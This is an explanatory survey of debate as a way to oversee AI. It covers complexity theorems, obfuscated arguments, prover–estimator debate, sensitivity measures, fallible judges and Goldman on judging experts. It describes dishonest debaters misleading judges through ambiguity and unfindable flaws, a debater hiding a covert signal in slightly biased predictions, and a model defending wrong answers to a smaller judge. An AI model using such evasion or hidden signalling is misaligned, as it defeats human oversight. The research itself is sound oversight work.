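Alice first writes down a value for every gate. Bob then either accepts her table or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. Here he names gate 3. The judge looks up Alice's values for gate 3 and its two inputs and sees that Alice has 1 AND 1 equal to 0, so Bob wins.

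Alice can't avoid this by putting the false value at a different gate. If every value in her table followed from its inputs, the output would be correct, so a false output means at least one gate is wrong. If Alice is honest, every gate Bob could name will pass.

Naming one of four gates takes 2 bits, and the three values take 1 bit each, so the judge reads 5 bits. In general she reads at most

log₂(number of gates) + 3

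bits. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits out of more than a million. A judge who picked gates at random would find a single faulty one about once in a million tries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then use the same method on the judge's own work. In many debates the judge would need a long calculation to get from the transcript to a verdict. Alice can write out that calculation as well, and Bob can point to one gate in it. If the calculation takes n³ gates for an input of n bits, the judge reads about 3 log₂ n + 3 bits, which is 63 when n is a million. This leads to their main theorem:

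PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

DQC(f), the debate query complexity of f, is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read to decide f correctly. O(log n) means at most a fixed multiple of log n. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the addition that the computation may use a moderately long set of notes prepared in advance for each input length. If a fast judge can settle a problem by debate, a judge who reads only O(log n) bits can settle it too.

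For an input of a million bits, any function that depends on every bit needs at least 20 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows some multiple of that for harder problems, as in the example with 63. This is a little weaker than their claim that about 20 queries are enough however complex the problem.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice has to fill in the whole table, and Bob has to find the bad gate in it. The paper leaves open what happens when that power is limited.

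It can also be hard for a human judge to understand the step she is shown. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied, where Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debaters may have to narrow their disagreement to one small inference. The judge may still not know what the terms mean, but she might be able to see whether the conclusion follows from statements both sides accept.

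### Debates about icebergs and water pipes

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate on people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem well argued before a judge who knew much less physics. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floated in water, and the judge had to decide whether the water level would rise, fall or stay the same when the ice melted. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

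Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could dodge a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject. So the team made the debaters break their arguments into short claims and pick one to argue about in the next round, much as Bob picks half of a range.

The dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. The first half is true if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but the second half needs it to mean the ice and the air. Whichever half the honest debater attacked, the dishonest debater could choose the meaning that made that half true.

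The team's remedy, the original form of cross-examination, was to question a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which half is under attack, so it can't adjust its meaning to avoid the attack. If it gives different answers when asked several times, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as questioning a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate.

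Barnes and colleagues had no remedy for the next problem, a flawed argument whose flaw the honest debater can't find. It came up in a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes, in which Barnes played both sides. As the honest debater, she was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and which seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. She was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say which step was at fault.

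A judge reading the transcript might well have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing and given the right verdict. But the judge would have reached it by weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) believed they could build an argument like the one about the pipes for every physics question they had been studying. They called this an obfuscated argument. It is long and fails if even a few of its steps are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the error is.

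Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says that the number is not prime. A quick test confirms this without revealing the factors, and he adds a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

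At least one of these is false. In the prime-counting game, Bob would now pick the false half. Here the honest debater doesn't know which half is false, because finding out would be a step towards factoring the number, and nobody is publicly known to have factored it. If the debaters keep splitting until there are a million ranges, at most two of them contain a factor. A range picked at random will almost certainly contain none, so the dishonest debater's claim about it will be true.

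The dishonest debater can also complain that there must be a mistake in the proof that the primality test works, even though she can't say where, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

Barnes and Christiano don't think that a judge would be fooled in this case. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof of a primality test is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is a sign that there isn't one. But an expert who looks at an obfuscated physics argument may only have a feeling, from solving many such problems, that its approach is messy, and may have no way to convey that feeling to the judge.

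They also give a recipe for hiding an error in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim G. She picks another claim P that is about as likely to be true as false, and offers two steps:

1. If P, then G.
2. If step 1 is true, then G.

Together the steps imply G. In formal logic, "if P, then G" is false only when P is true and G is false. So if P is true, step 1 is false and step 2 is true, and if P is false, the reverse holds. Exactly one step is wrong, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether P is true. She then defends each step the same way, each time using a new claim whose truth is unknown. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

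Now suppose the engineer defends his bridge with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and he doesn't know which. The second engineer has seen a nearly identical bridge sag under half the load, so he is sure that the conclusion is wrong. But the argument doesn't mention that bridge, and he can't find the error either. He can only tell the manager that some step is wrong. If she checks one step at random, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and checking 100 different steps raises that to 1 in 10.

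Suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are correct and the second engineer is the dishonest one. He too says that some step is wrong and that he can't find it. Every step the manager checks will pass. If she began by thinking the two cases were equally likely, 100 passes should make her only about 53% confident that the argument is sound, since a flawed argument would also have passed 90% of the time.

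The judge also can't fix this with a rule about which side has the burden of proof. If she accepts every argument in which the opponent can't find a flaw, obfuscated arguments will win. If she rejects every argument the opponent insists is flawed, no long argument will succeed.

The judge can't distrust long arguments either, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for some of their physics questions and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway through. The widest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To side with the honest debater on such claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a fine point of physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect of her.

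They concluded that when the honest debater's computing power is limited, a judge can trust only arguments he could have checked in full. In complexity theory terms, debate can then solve only problems in MA rather than PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which one reasoner can write out a complete argument and a fast judge can check it using random numbers. But many experts are justifiably 90% confident in answers they could never prove step by step to a layperson.

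The factoring example shows that obfuscated arguments are possible as long as factoring is hard. The evidence that people can produce them at will in ordinary subjects is much weaker. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that people can do this. They had written some such arguments and judged for themselves that the flaws were hard to find. Barnes was still pessimistic, particularly about subjects such as quantum physics, where she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

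### An honest debater with limited time

An honest debater can always find the flaw in an argument short enough to check from beginning to end. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) bases its protocol on such arguments.

Human judgement can be modelled as an oracle that answers yes-or-no questions such as "does this study have a clear flaw?". Debate still works with such an oracle, but proofs from a single reasoner can fail. In a debate, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, including her prediction of a person's answer wherever a step needs human judgement. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

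If the computation has T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of questions put to people does not depend on T. In the bridge example, the second engineer would read all 1,000 steps and point out the false one.

The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Its example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review leaves out any study with a clear flaw. Alice predicts that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%.

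This version also needs a limit on how far errors can build up, because thousands of slightly wrong predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion. The paper expresses this limit as a number K. If no prediction is off by more than ε, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most K × ε. The number of human answers needed to settle a dispute grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T. Even with K = 1, the paper's formula calls for about 20 million answers on a single disputed prediction. Proofs of this kind rarely aim for the smallest possible number, but "constant" here means only that the number doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

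To get these guarantees, the protocol gives up the exponentially large arguments that the original proposal was meant to reach. Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and the honest debater has to be able to work through all of it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this may be impractical because an AI system may answer a question in a few steps using a rule of thumb learned in training, while the full justification for that rule might be as long as the training data.

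Expanding only the step in dispute would keep the argument short, but it would allow obfuscated arguments again. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take a million smaller steps to explain to a person. Explaining them all would take a billion steps, while explaining only the one Bob picks would take about a million. But Bob has to pick before he sees the explanations, and Alice can fill her 1,000 steps with claims that neither of them can check. For example, each step could claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in a different range.

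*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that Bob could test Alice by multiplying two primes of his own choosing and asking a fresh copy of her about the factors. If she claims to know and gets it wrong, he can prove it. This works only if Bob's number looks just like the ones in the real dispute, and for some problems nobody can efficiently make such an example with a known answer. Alice could also say that she doesn't know, which would count against her only if the judge had reason to think that the two problems were equally hard. A later protocol, prover–estimator debate, takes a different approach, which assumes that small errors in the sub-claims don't change the conclusion.

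### A correct verdict from slanted evidence

All these protocols aim to make the judge reach the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can help the judge reach it and still influence what else the judge comes to believe. Suppose Alice has to show that a bridge is unsafe, which is true, and also wants to suggest that the owners neglected its maintenance. If the bridge has many faults, any serious one will prove that it is unsafe, so Alice can choose the ones that look like neglect. She makes no false statement that Bob could challenge.

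Holland and his co-authors proved a version of this for the 2023 protocol with varying human judgements. The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's predictions, since even an honest debater can only estimate them. Alice can use this tolerance to send a signal. Suppose the honest prediction at every step is 50%, and she says 51% if she wants to convey "neglect" and 49% if she doesn't. The protocol uses her predictions to draw a yes or no at each step. Ten steps would reveal almost nothing, but over 10,000 steps, saying 51% would produce about 5,100 yeses and saying 49% about 4,900, while chance would typically shift either total by about 50.

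The amount of information Alice can pass on grows in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias, until she has conveyed everything she wanted to. Her chance of winning the debate hardly changes as long as the bias stays below a limit, which is at most 1 in 2,400 with the constants in the proof. With a bias that small, a clear signal would take millions of steps. A debater who chooses which cracks to photograph could presumably convey the message much faster, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

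The theorem measures how much the transcript reveals about a fact the judge was not asked to assess, but not whether she notices or whether her beliefs change. Holland and colleagues worry that such signals could steer her interpretation, but they tested no human or model judges.

Holland and colleagues also propose a partial defence, in which Bob can challenge Alice's average error over a run of recent steps. Errors that lean the same way add up, while honest errors tend to cancel out, so checking a run of 100 steps can expose a bias about ten times smaller than checking one step can. Settling such a challenge takes the judge more work. A bias that switched direction from step to step, in a pattern known to someone reading the transcript, would also cancel out of the average. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the steady bias they studied.

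## Conclusions that survive small errors in their support

The second engineer could not help the manager with the 1,000-step argument because one false step was enough to ruin it and he could not find that step. Other conclusions can survive a few errors. Suppose a claim about a field of research is false only if dozens of the cited papers are bad. If the claim is false, the judge can find a bad paper by checking papers at random, even if neither debater knows where the errors are.

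### Sixty-six papers or fifty

The earlier claim that a statistical assumption is justified depends on whether a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Suppose the field has 99 papers and Alice lists 66 of them as correct and supportive. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob then picks one of the 66 at random for the judge to check, the chance that it does not qualify is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than 1 in 4.

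Li and colleagues derive the 1/4 for a field of any size. Alice says that two thirds of the papers qualify, but at most half do, so her false entries make up at least 1/6 of the field, which is at least 1/4 of the papers she says qualify. A false claim therefore survives k independent checks with probability at most (3/4)ᵏ. For 11 checks this is about 4%, so the judge catches the lie more than 95% of the time. The judge would still need only 11 checks if the field had 99,000 papers.

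Now suppose Alice lists only 50 of the 99 papers. If just one of them is bad, she loses her majority. A single random check has a 1 in 50 chance of finding that paper, and Bob would have to check 48 of the 50 to have at least a 95% chance of finding it.

### Measuring sensitivity

Li and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims for which changing exactly the truth values Alice gave them would reverse the conclusion. If Alice lists 66 papers, any 17 of them form a sensitive block, whereas if she lists 50, any single paper is one.

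Bob now spreads weights over the sub-claims so that every sensitive block carries a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight with which he can do this. With q sub-claims and weights t₁ to t_q, it is the solution of a linear program:

minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q

subject to tᵢ ≥ 0 for every sub-claim i, and Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in each sensitive block.

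Bob puts a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. He has to put a weight of 1 on each of the 50 papers, so ρ is 50.

| Claim | Alice's sub-claims | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support the method | 66 do | 3.9 |
| Most of 99 papers support the method | 50 do | 50 |
| All 200 joints are sound | Each joint is sound | 200 |
| 9,991 has a divisor from 2 to 99 | 97 is one, and the other numbers are not | 1 |
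| 9,973 has no divisor from 2 to 99 | None of the 98 numbers is one | 98 |

A certificate such as the factor 97 has the lowest possible sensitivity because the judge has only one thing to check. The last row shows that sensitivity is a property of the argument, not the claim, since 9,973 also has a short certificate of a different kind.

Bob uses the weights to choose which sub-claim to check, picking sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all gives the true conclusion. That block has a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of her wrong sub-claims with probability at least 1/ρ.

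Some sub-claims deserve more weight than others. Suppose a bridge is safe only if the ground survey is right and a majority of 99 load tests came out well, and Alice lists 66 good tests. Bob puts a weight of 1 on the survey and 1/17 on each listed test, so the total weight ρ is about 4.9. He checks the survey about one time in five, and he catches a false claim that the bridge is safe at least that often. If he picked one of the 67 items with equal probability instead, he would miss a false survey 66 times in 67.

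The formal definition of fractional block sensitivity takes the liar's side. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B, and then:

maximize Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks

subject to w_B ≥ 0, and Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain any one sub-claim.

This describes a liar who puts her errors in a randomly chosen block, while trying to make each sub-claim false as rarely as possible. With 66 papers, she would choose 17 at random. By strong duality for linear programs, both versions give the same ρ, so Bob's best plan for finding errors does exactly as well as Alice's best plan for hiding them allows.

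### A debate that penalizes fragile arguments

Li and colleagues turned this into a debate protocol. The parties first agree on a rule for combining sub-claims and a limit on the sensitivity ρ. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and gives each a truth value. She loses if the rule doesn't then produce her own conclusion. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument, and she also loses if it is over the limit. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random using his weights, and Alice has to defend it in the same way. After d rounds, the sub-claim is small enough for the judge to settle.

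In each round, a lie at one level leads to a lie at the next with probability at least 1/ρ, unless Alice has already lost. A false claim therefore loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If the limit ρ is 4, there are three rounds, and Alice names q = 99 sub-claims each time, a single debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and 191 debates catch it more than 95% of the time. The judge answers one small question per debate, or 191 in total, while checking everything at the bottom would take 99³, or 970,299. In general, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to ρᵈ instead of qᵈ.

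If Alice's claim is true and she defends it with correct, robust sub-claims, she wins whatever Bob does. The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments by not requiring Bob to know which sub-claims are false. When Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of a million ranges, her argument has a sensitivity of a million, and Bob can object to that sensitivity without looking for a factor.

An honest proof with 1,000 steps fails the same test, so Alice loses even if every step is correct, unless she can find a sturdier argument for the same conclusion. Li and colleagues regard this as a natural restriction when each step depends on imprecise human judgement, because a long series of such steps is unlikely to be entirely right. But it means the protocol rejects some claims that both debaters know to be true.

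Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Suppose every decomposition in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two questions at the bottom are the same. Alice can then hide her errors so that m questions expose them with probability at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 95% of the time on both true and false claims, Bob and the judge together must ask people at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. When ρ is 4 and d is 3, that is 58 questions. The protocol uses 191, about three times as many, and the ratio stays about the same in larger trees.

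This count includes the questions Bob asks while preparing his case. The 2023 protocol in which Alice writes out her whole argument needs only one answer from the judge, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 bottom-level claims themselves.

Sumcheck avoids these limits because the judge has a formula and can evaluate it at new points. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do the same for human judgement, since that would require something like its source code.

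### One reasoner and an oracle

Without Bob, the manager is in a worse position. Suppose an expert answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the engineer's conclusion is whether the number of yeses is even. The engineer lies about one answer, chosen at random, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest engineer would if the expert had given that answer, so nothing in his messages can reveal the lie. The manager can catch him only by asking the expert that question herself, and if she asks ten of the questions, she has a 1% chance of including the right one.

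*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) turns this kind of reasoning into a theorem about oracles whose answers are random. For some computations of t steps, the number of questions the judge must ask the oracle grows in proportion to t, so a proof from a single reasoner saves her almost no work. Questioning the reasoner over many rounds doesn't help, nor does assuming that the reasoner has limited computing power.

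Chen and colleagues avoid this theorem by considering only robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose again that there are 1,000 questions, but that any 5% of the answers can be wrong without changing the output. A reasoner who reports a false output must then have given more than 50 wrong answers, and the manager has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them by checking 59 answers at random.

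The manager also has to make sure that the engineer committed to his answers before she chose which ones to check. Later questions may depend on earlier answers. If an expert reports rust on a joint, the engineer might then ask how deep it goes, so the manager has to check that he asked the right question and reported the right answer. In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the reasoner first sends short checksums of the questions and answers, and later proves that everything he reveals is consistent with them. In the most efficient version, the judge asks the oracle a number of questions proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. That version is secure only against reasoners who cannot break the cryptography.

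Robustness in this sense is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer has equal weight. The conclusion about the bridge, which depends on a ground survey and 99 load tests, has a sensitivity of only 4.9, but it isn't robust because one wrong answer about the survey reverses it. On the other hand, Chen and colleagues' method doesn't require an honest opponent. It does require someone to write down the whole computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice split up her claims during the debate.

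Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against stray mistakes, but an argument that needs every step to be right is still fragile. If the manager gets three opinions on each of 1,000 steps, two wrong opinions out of the 3,000 still ruin the argument if they are about the same step. Redundancy helps more when it comes from separate lines of evidence for the conclusion.

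Chen and colleagues also found a protocol that works for fragile computations and has the judge ask only one question, but it requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be rewritten in that form, but nobody knows how to do this for a person's opinions.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another solution, in which the expert digitally signs each answer. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but forging one would require the expert's secret signing key. Checking signatures is an ordinary calculation, so the engineer can give the manager a short proof that he holds 1,000 signed answers and combined them correctly. This works even for the count of yeses, where one wrong answer matters. However, the manager now has to trust whoever holds the signing key, and a signature shows only that the expert gave an answer, which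 may still be wrong.

### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Li and colleagues' protocol grew out of prover–estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives its corrected form. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with that sub-claim until they reach a question for a human judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate was, but only if she named the right direction.

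In the 1,000-step argument where exactly one step is false and nobody knows which, Bob can defend himself without finding the flaw by giving every step a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever step Alice picks is almost certainly true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points and she earns almost nothing.

A dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all 1,000 steps are true. He would be claiming that exactly one step is false, which makes the conclusion false, though each estimate would be off by only 0.1 percentage points. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest Alice to use stable decompositions. A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims' probabilities can reverse the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. In the example with 66 papers, Bob cannot deny the conclusion outright without giving at least one good paper a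 17 in 66 chance of being bad. Alice can pick that paper and earn a substantial reward. The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round, so her gain when Bob's estimates are finally checked against a human answer outweighs her earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. The two protocols therefore handle the same arguments, but their guarantees differ. In prover–estimator debate, an honest Bob beats a dishonest Alice only on average over many questions, and his winning strategy depends on hers. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the same strategy works for Bob on every question, whatever Alice does.

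The proof for prover–estimator debate also shows only that good estimates exist. It constructs them using the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on training to find good estimates instead. Their bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims. For 5 sub-claims this factor is 32,768. For 99 it is about 10⁸⁹, so the theorem has no practical use for a vote among 99 papers.

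The main theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong. Its definition of stability used the conditional probability of one sub-claim given the others, while the corrected definition treats each sub-claim separately. Three researchers, who also worked on Li and colleagues' protocol, found and fixed the error, then joined the paper as co-authors.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the claims people care about may fall into two groups. In mathematics, conclusions depend on every step, and debaters could supply proofs in Lean for a machine to check. In empirical science, conclusions often depend on a large amount of imperfect evidence, and debate could check those. They call this an optimistic hope. A claim such as "the bridge is safe" would need both kinds of checking.

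### Many papers from one source

A majority of 99 papers may not be strong evidence if most of the papers use the same data. Shared data doesn't undermine the sampling argument itself, however. If 60 of Alice's 66 papers are bad because they share a faulty dataset, Bob is very likely to draw one of them. Li and colleagues' bound holds for any pattern of errors, including errors that all have the same cause.

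The problem is the rule for combining sub-claims. Suppose Alice has 50 supporting papers out of 99, so the sensitivity is 50 and Bob could object. She finds that one of the 50 has led to 40 short follow-up reports on the same data, and she adds them to the list. She now has 90 supporting papers out of 139. Reversing that majority takes 21 errors, so the measured sensitivity drops to 90/21, or about 4.3, although she has no new evidence. If one of the original 50 turns out to be bad, she no longer has a majority of the original 99, but the expanded list still shows a clear majority of 89 out of 139.

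Li and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. Their rule has to give the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims have the right truth values, and people have to be able to verify that it does. The rule can reject decompositions that are too hard to assess. So a judge who uses the protocol can leave the individual papers to random checks, but she must decide herself whether counting those papers is a fair way to settle the question. A dishonest reasoner who wants an argument to look robust would do best to try to influence that decision.

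The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this among its open research problems. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes how people could become overconfident in a claim because an AI system offers many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. One idea on AISI's list is to apply the oversight method to the question of independence, for example by having Alice and Bob debate whether the 40 reports count separately. But a claim of independence is also coarse, and nobody has shown that such claims usually have sturdy decompositions.

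AISI also points out that human biases tend to be the same across people and over time. If five people each have a 20% chance of misjudging a paper, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time when their errors are independent, but 20% of the time when they all share the same blind spot. Asking fifty people would not help if they shared it too. The theorems don't protect against shared mistakes, because they use human answers as the standard of truth. If everyone would make the same mistake about a paper, the oracle's answer includes that mistake, and the protocol counts it as correct.

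AISI says that most real arguments also have at least one fragile point. For instance, Alice may have to restate the question more precisely before collecting evidence, and if she restates it wrongly, collecting more papers won't correct the conclusion. A few such points are manageable if everyone knows where they are. In the bridge example, the ground survey raised the sensitivity from about 3.9 to 4.9, which roughly doubles the number of debates when there are three rounds. But AISI thinks it is unrealistic to assume that both debaters will recognize every fragile point in an argument written in ordinary language.

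### When the judge makes mistakes too

So far the judge has been right about every paper she looked at. If she sometimes faults a good paper by mistake, each extra check also raises the chance that she rejects a true claim, as it did with Freivalds' test.

Zhang and colleagues work out how many checks a fallible judge should make. Let q̂ be the chance that a correctly performed check misses a false claim, and let c be the chance that the judge performs it correctly. Even if a botched check always lets the claim through, a false claim passes one check with probability at most

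1 − c(1 − q̂)

and passes n checks with probability at most the nth power of that. If the reasoner always answers adequately, a true claim passes all n with probability at least cⁿ. Both numbers fall as n grows. The limit on false acceptances therefore sets the smallest number of checks, and the limit on false rejections sets the largest.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the judge wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones. A correctly performed check misses a false claim 20% of the time. She has a 98.5% chance of performing the first check correctly, and this chance falls by 0.1 percentage points with each later check because she gets tired. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both targets.

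A fragile claim may have no such range. If Zhang and colleagues' conference schedule has 100 requirements, for example, its sensitivity is 100. An organizer who draws requirements at random and performs each check correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passes in a row to bring false acceptances below 5%. If she uses four fifths of her checks to follow up points from the conversation, she needs 1,663. Long before then, she will probably have rejected a good schedule by mistake. She would do better to check all 100 requirements once.

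When a claim can survive small errors in its support, the judge can accept it even if a few checks fail, which Zhang and colleagues' procedure does not allow. Suppose she checks 25 papers drawn at random from Alice's list of 66 and rejects the claim if three or more fail. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers are bad, and she accepts it at most 3.2% of the time. If every listed paper is good but she wrongly faults 2% of them, she rejects the claim 1.3% of the time. These figures assume that she recognizes every bad paper and that her mistakes are independent.

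Splitting a large check into small ones leaves the judge less effort for each check and requires a true claim to pass all of them. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting can still help if each small check is so much less demanding than the large one that the gain in reliability outweighs both disadvantages. In their model, reliability falls exponentially with mental load. A more expert judge benefits less from splitting because she can manage the large check anyway.

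For the matrix product from earlier, the limits are 5% on false acceptances and 10% on false rejections. The small checks are rounds of Freivalds' test, and the large one is the full multiplication.

| Review | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large check | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |
| One large check, if its mental load is half as great | 3.4% | 96.6% | Yes |

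Five is the only number of small checks that meets both targets, since four accept too many false claims and six reject too many true ones. The advantage over the large check depends on the assumed mental load. If multiplying the matrices is half as demanding as assumed, the large check also meets both targets and rejects fewer true claims.

The study had no human participants. Measuring people's average success rate would not be enough for the guarantee, because it has to hold for the hardest checks a reasoner can devise, including ones where the reasoner gives accurate answers but presents them confusingly.

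Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. These had no prescribed checks, so the theorems do not apply to them. In two tests, Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions, and a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, judged the answers. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers in the first test and 9.1% in the second, where Sonnet had information that the judge was a smaller model.

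The same pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged, but only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. For a judge like that, there may be no number of checks that meets both targets.

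## How novices and experts judge difficult work

A manager who can't check either engineer's argument may still be able to judge the engineers. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked when a novice has good reason to trust one of two experts who contradict each other. Socrates raises a similar question in Plato's *Charmides*, asking whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

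Goldman assumes that the novice can't become an expert in time and has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to use. A manager whose engineers contradict each other can't believe both, so she can't rely on the principle, held by some philosophers, that we are entitled to believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she could use instead: how the experts argue, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

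### Watching two experts argue

Most of the premises in an expert's argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. She usually can't tell how well they support the conclusion either. But she can see how a debate between experts goes. If two engineers disagree and only one answers every objection, she can infer that he probably knows more, even though she can't assess his answers.

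Goldman calls this evidence inconclusive. He trusts speed and fluency even less, since a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that a confident manner is an especially poor guide where people pay for it, as in adversarial courts.

Obfuscated arguments would make this kind of evidence unreliable. A novice who scored the debate about the water pipes by counting unanswered arguments would have counted one against the honest side.

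### Counting the experts who agree

If a third engineer also says the bridge is safe, the manager has more evidence only if his opinion depends on the bridge and not just on what the first engineer said. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. When the first engineer, X, calls the bridge safe, her odds that it is safe are multiplied by

P(X says safe | safe) / P(X says safe | unsafe)

When another engineer, Y, agrees, they are multiplied again by

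P(Y says safe | X says safe, and it is safe) / P(Y says safe | X says safe, and it is unsafe)

Suppose X calls 80% of safe bridges safe, but also 20% of unsafe ones. If the manager starts with even odds that a bridge is safe, and X calls it safe, her odds rise to 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. The effect of Y's agreement depends on how Y reached his opinion.

| How Y forms his opinion | Chance he agrees if the bridge is safe | Chance he agrees if it is unsafe | Manager's confidence after both |
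|---|---|---|---|
| Does his own calculations | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Reads X's report and checks part of it | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Copies X | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Agrees with X 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The same reasoning applies to a guru with a thousand devoted followers, or to a rumour that someone hears from four people who all got it from the same source.

A small group can therefore outweigh a larger one. If three engineers who worked separately call the bridge unsafe, and ten who all copied one report call it safe, the odds are 64 to 4 that it is unsafe. To weigh the opinions this way, the manager has to know who copied whom. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the manager could assume the engineers were independent unless she had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field have very often been influenced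 by the same colleagues.

David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation above does assume that the manager already knows how reliable X is. If she doesn't, she might learn something about his reliability from the forty engineers' decision to copy him, provided they chose him for his results. Their agreement would then be evidence about the bridge only because it is evidence about X.

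### Credentials, interests and past results

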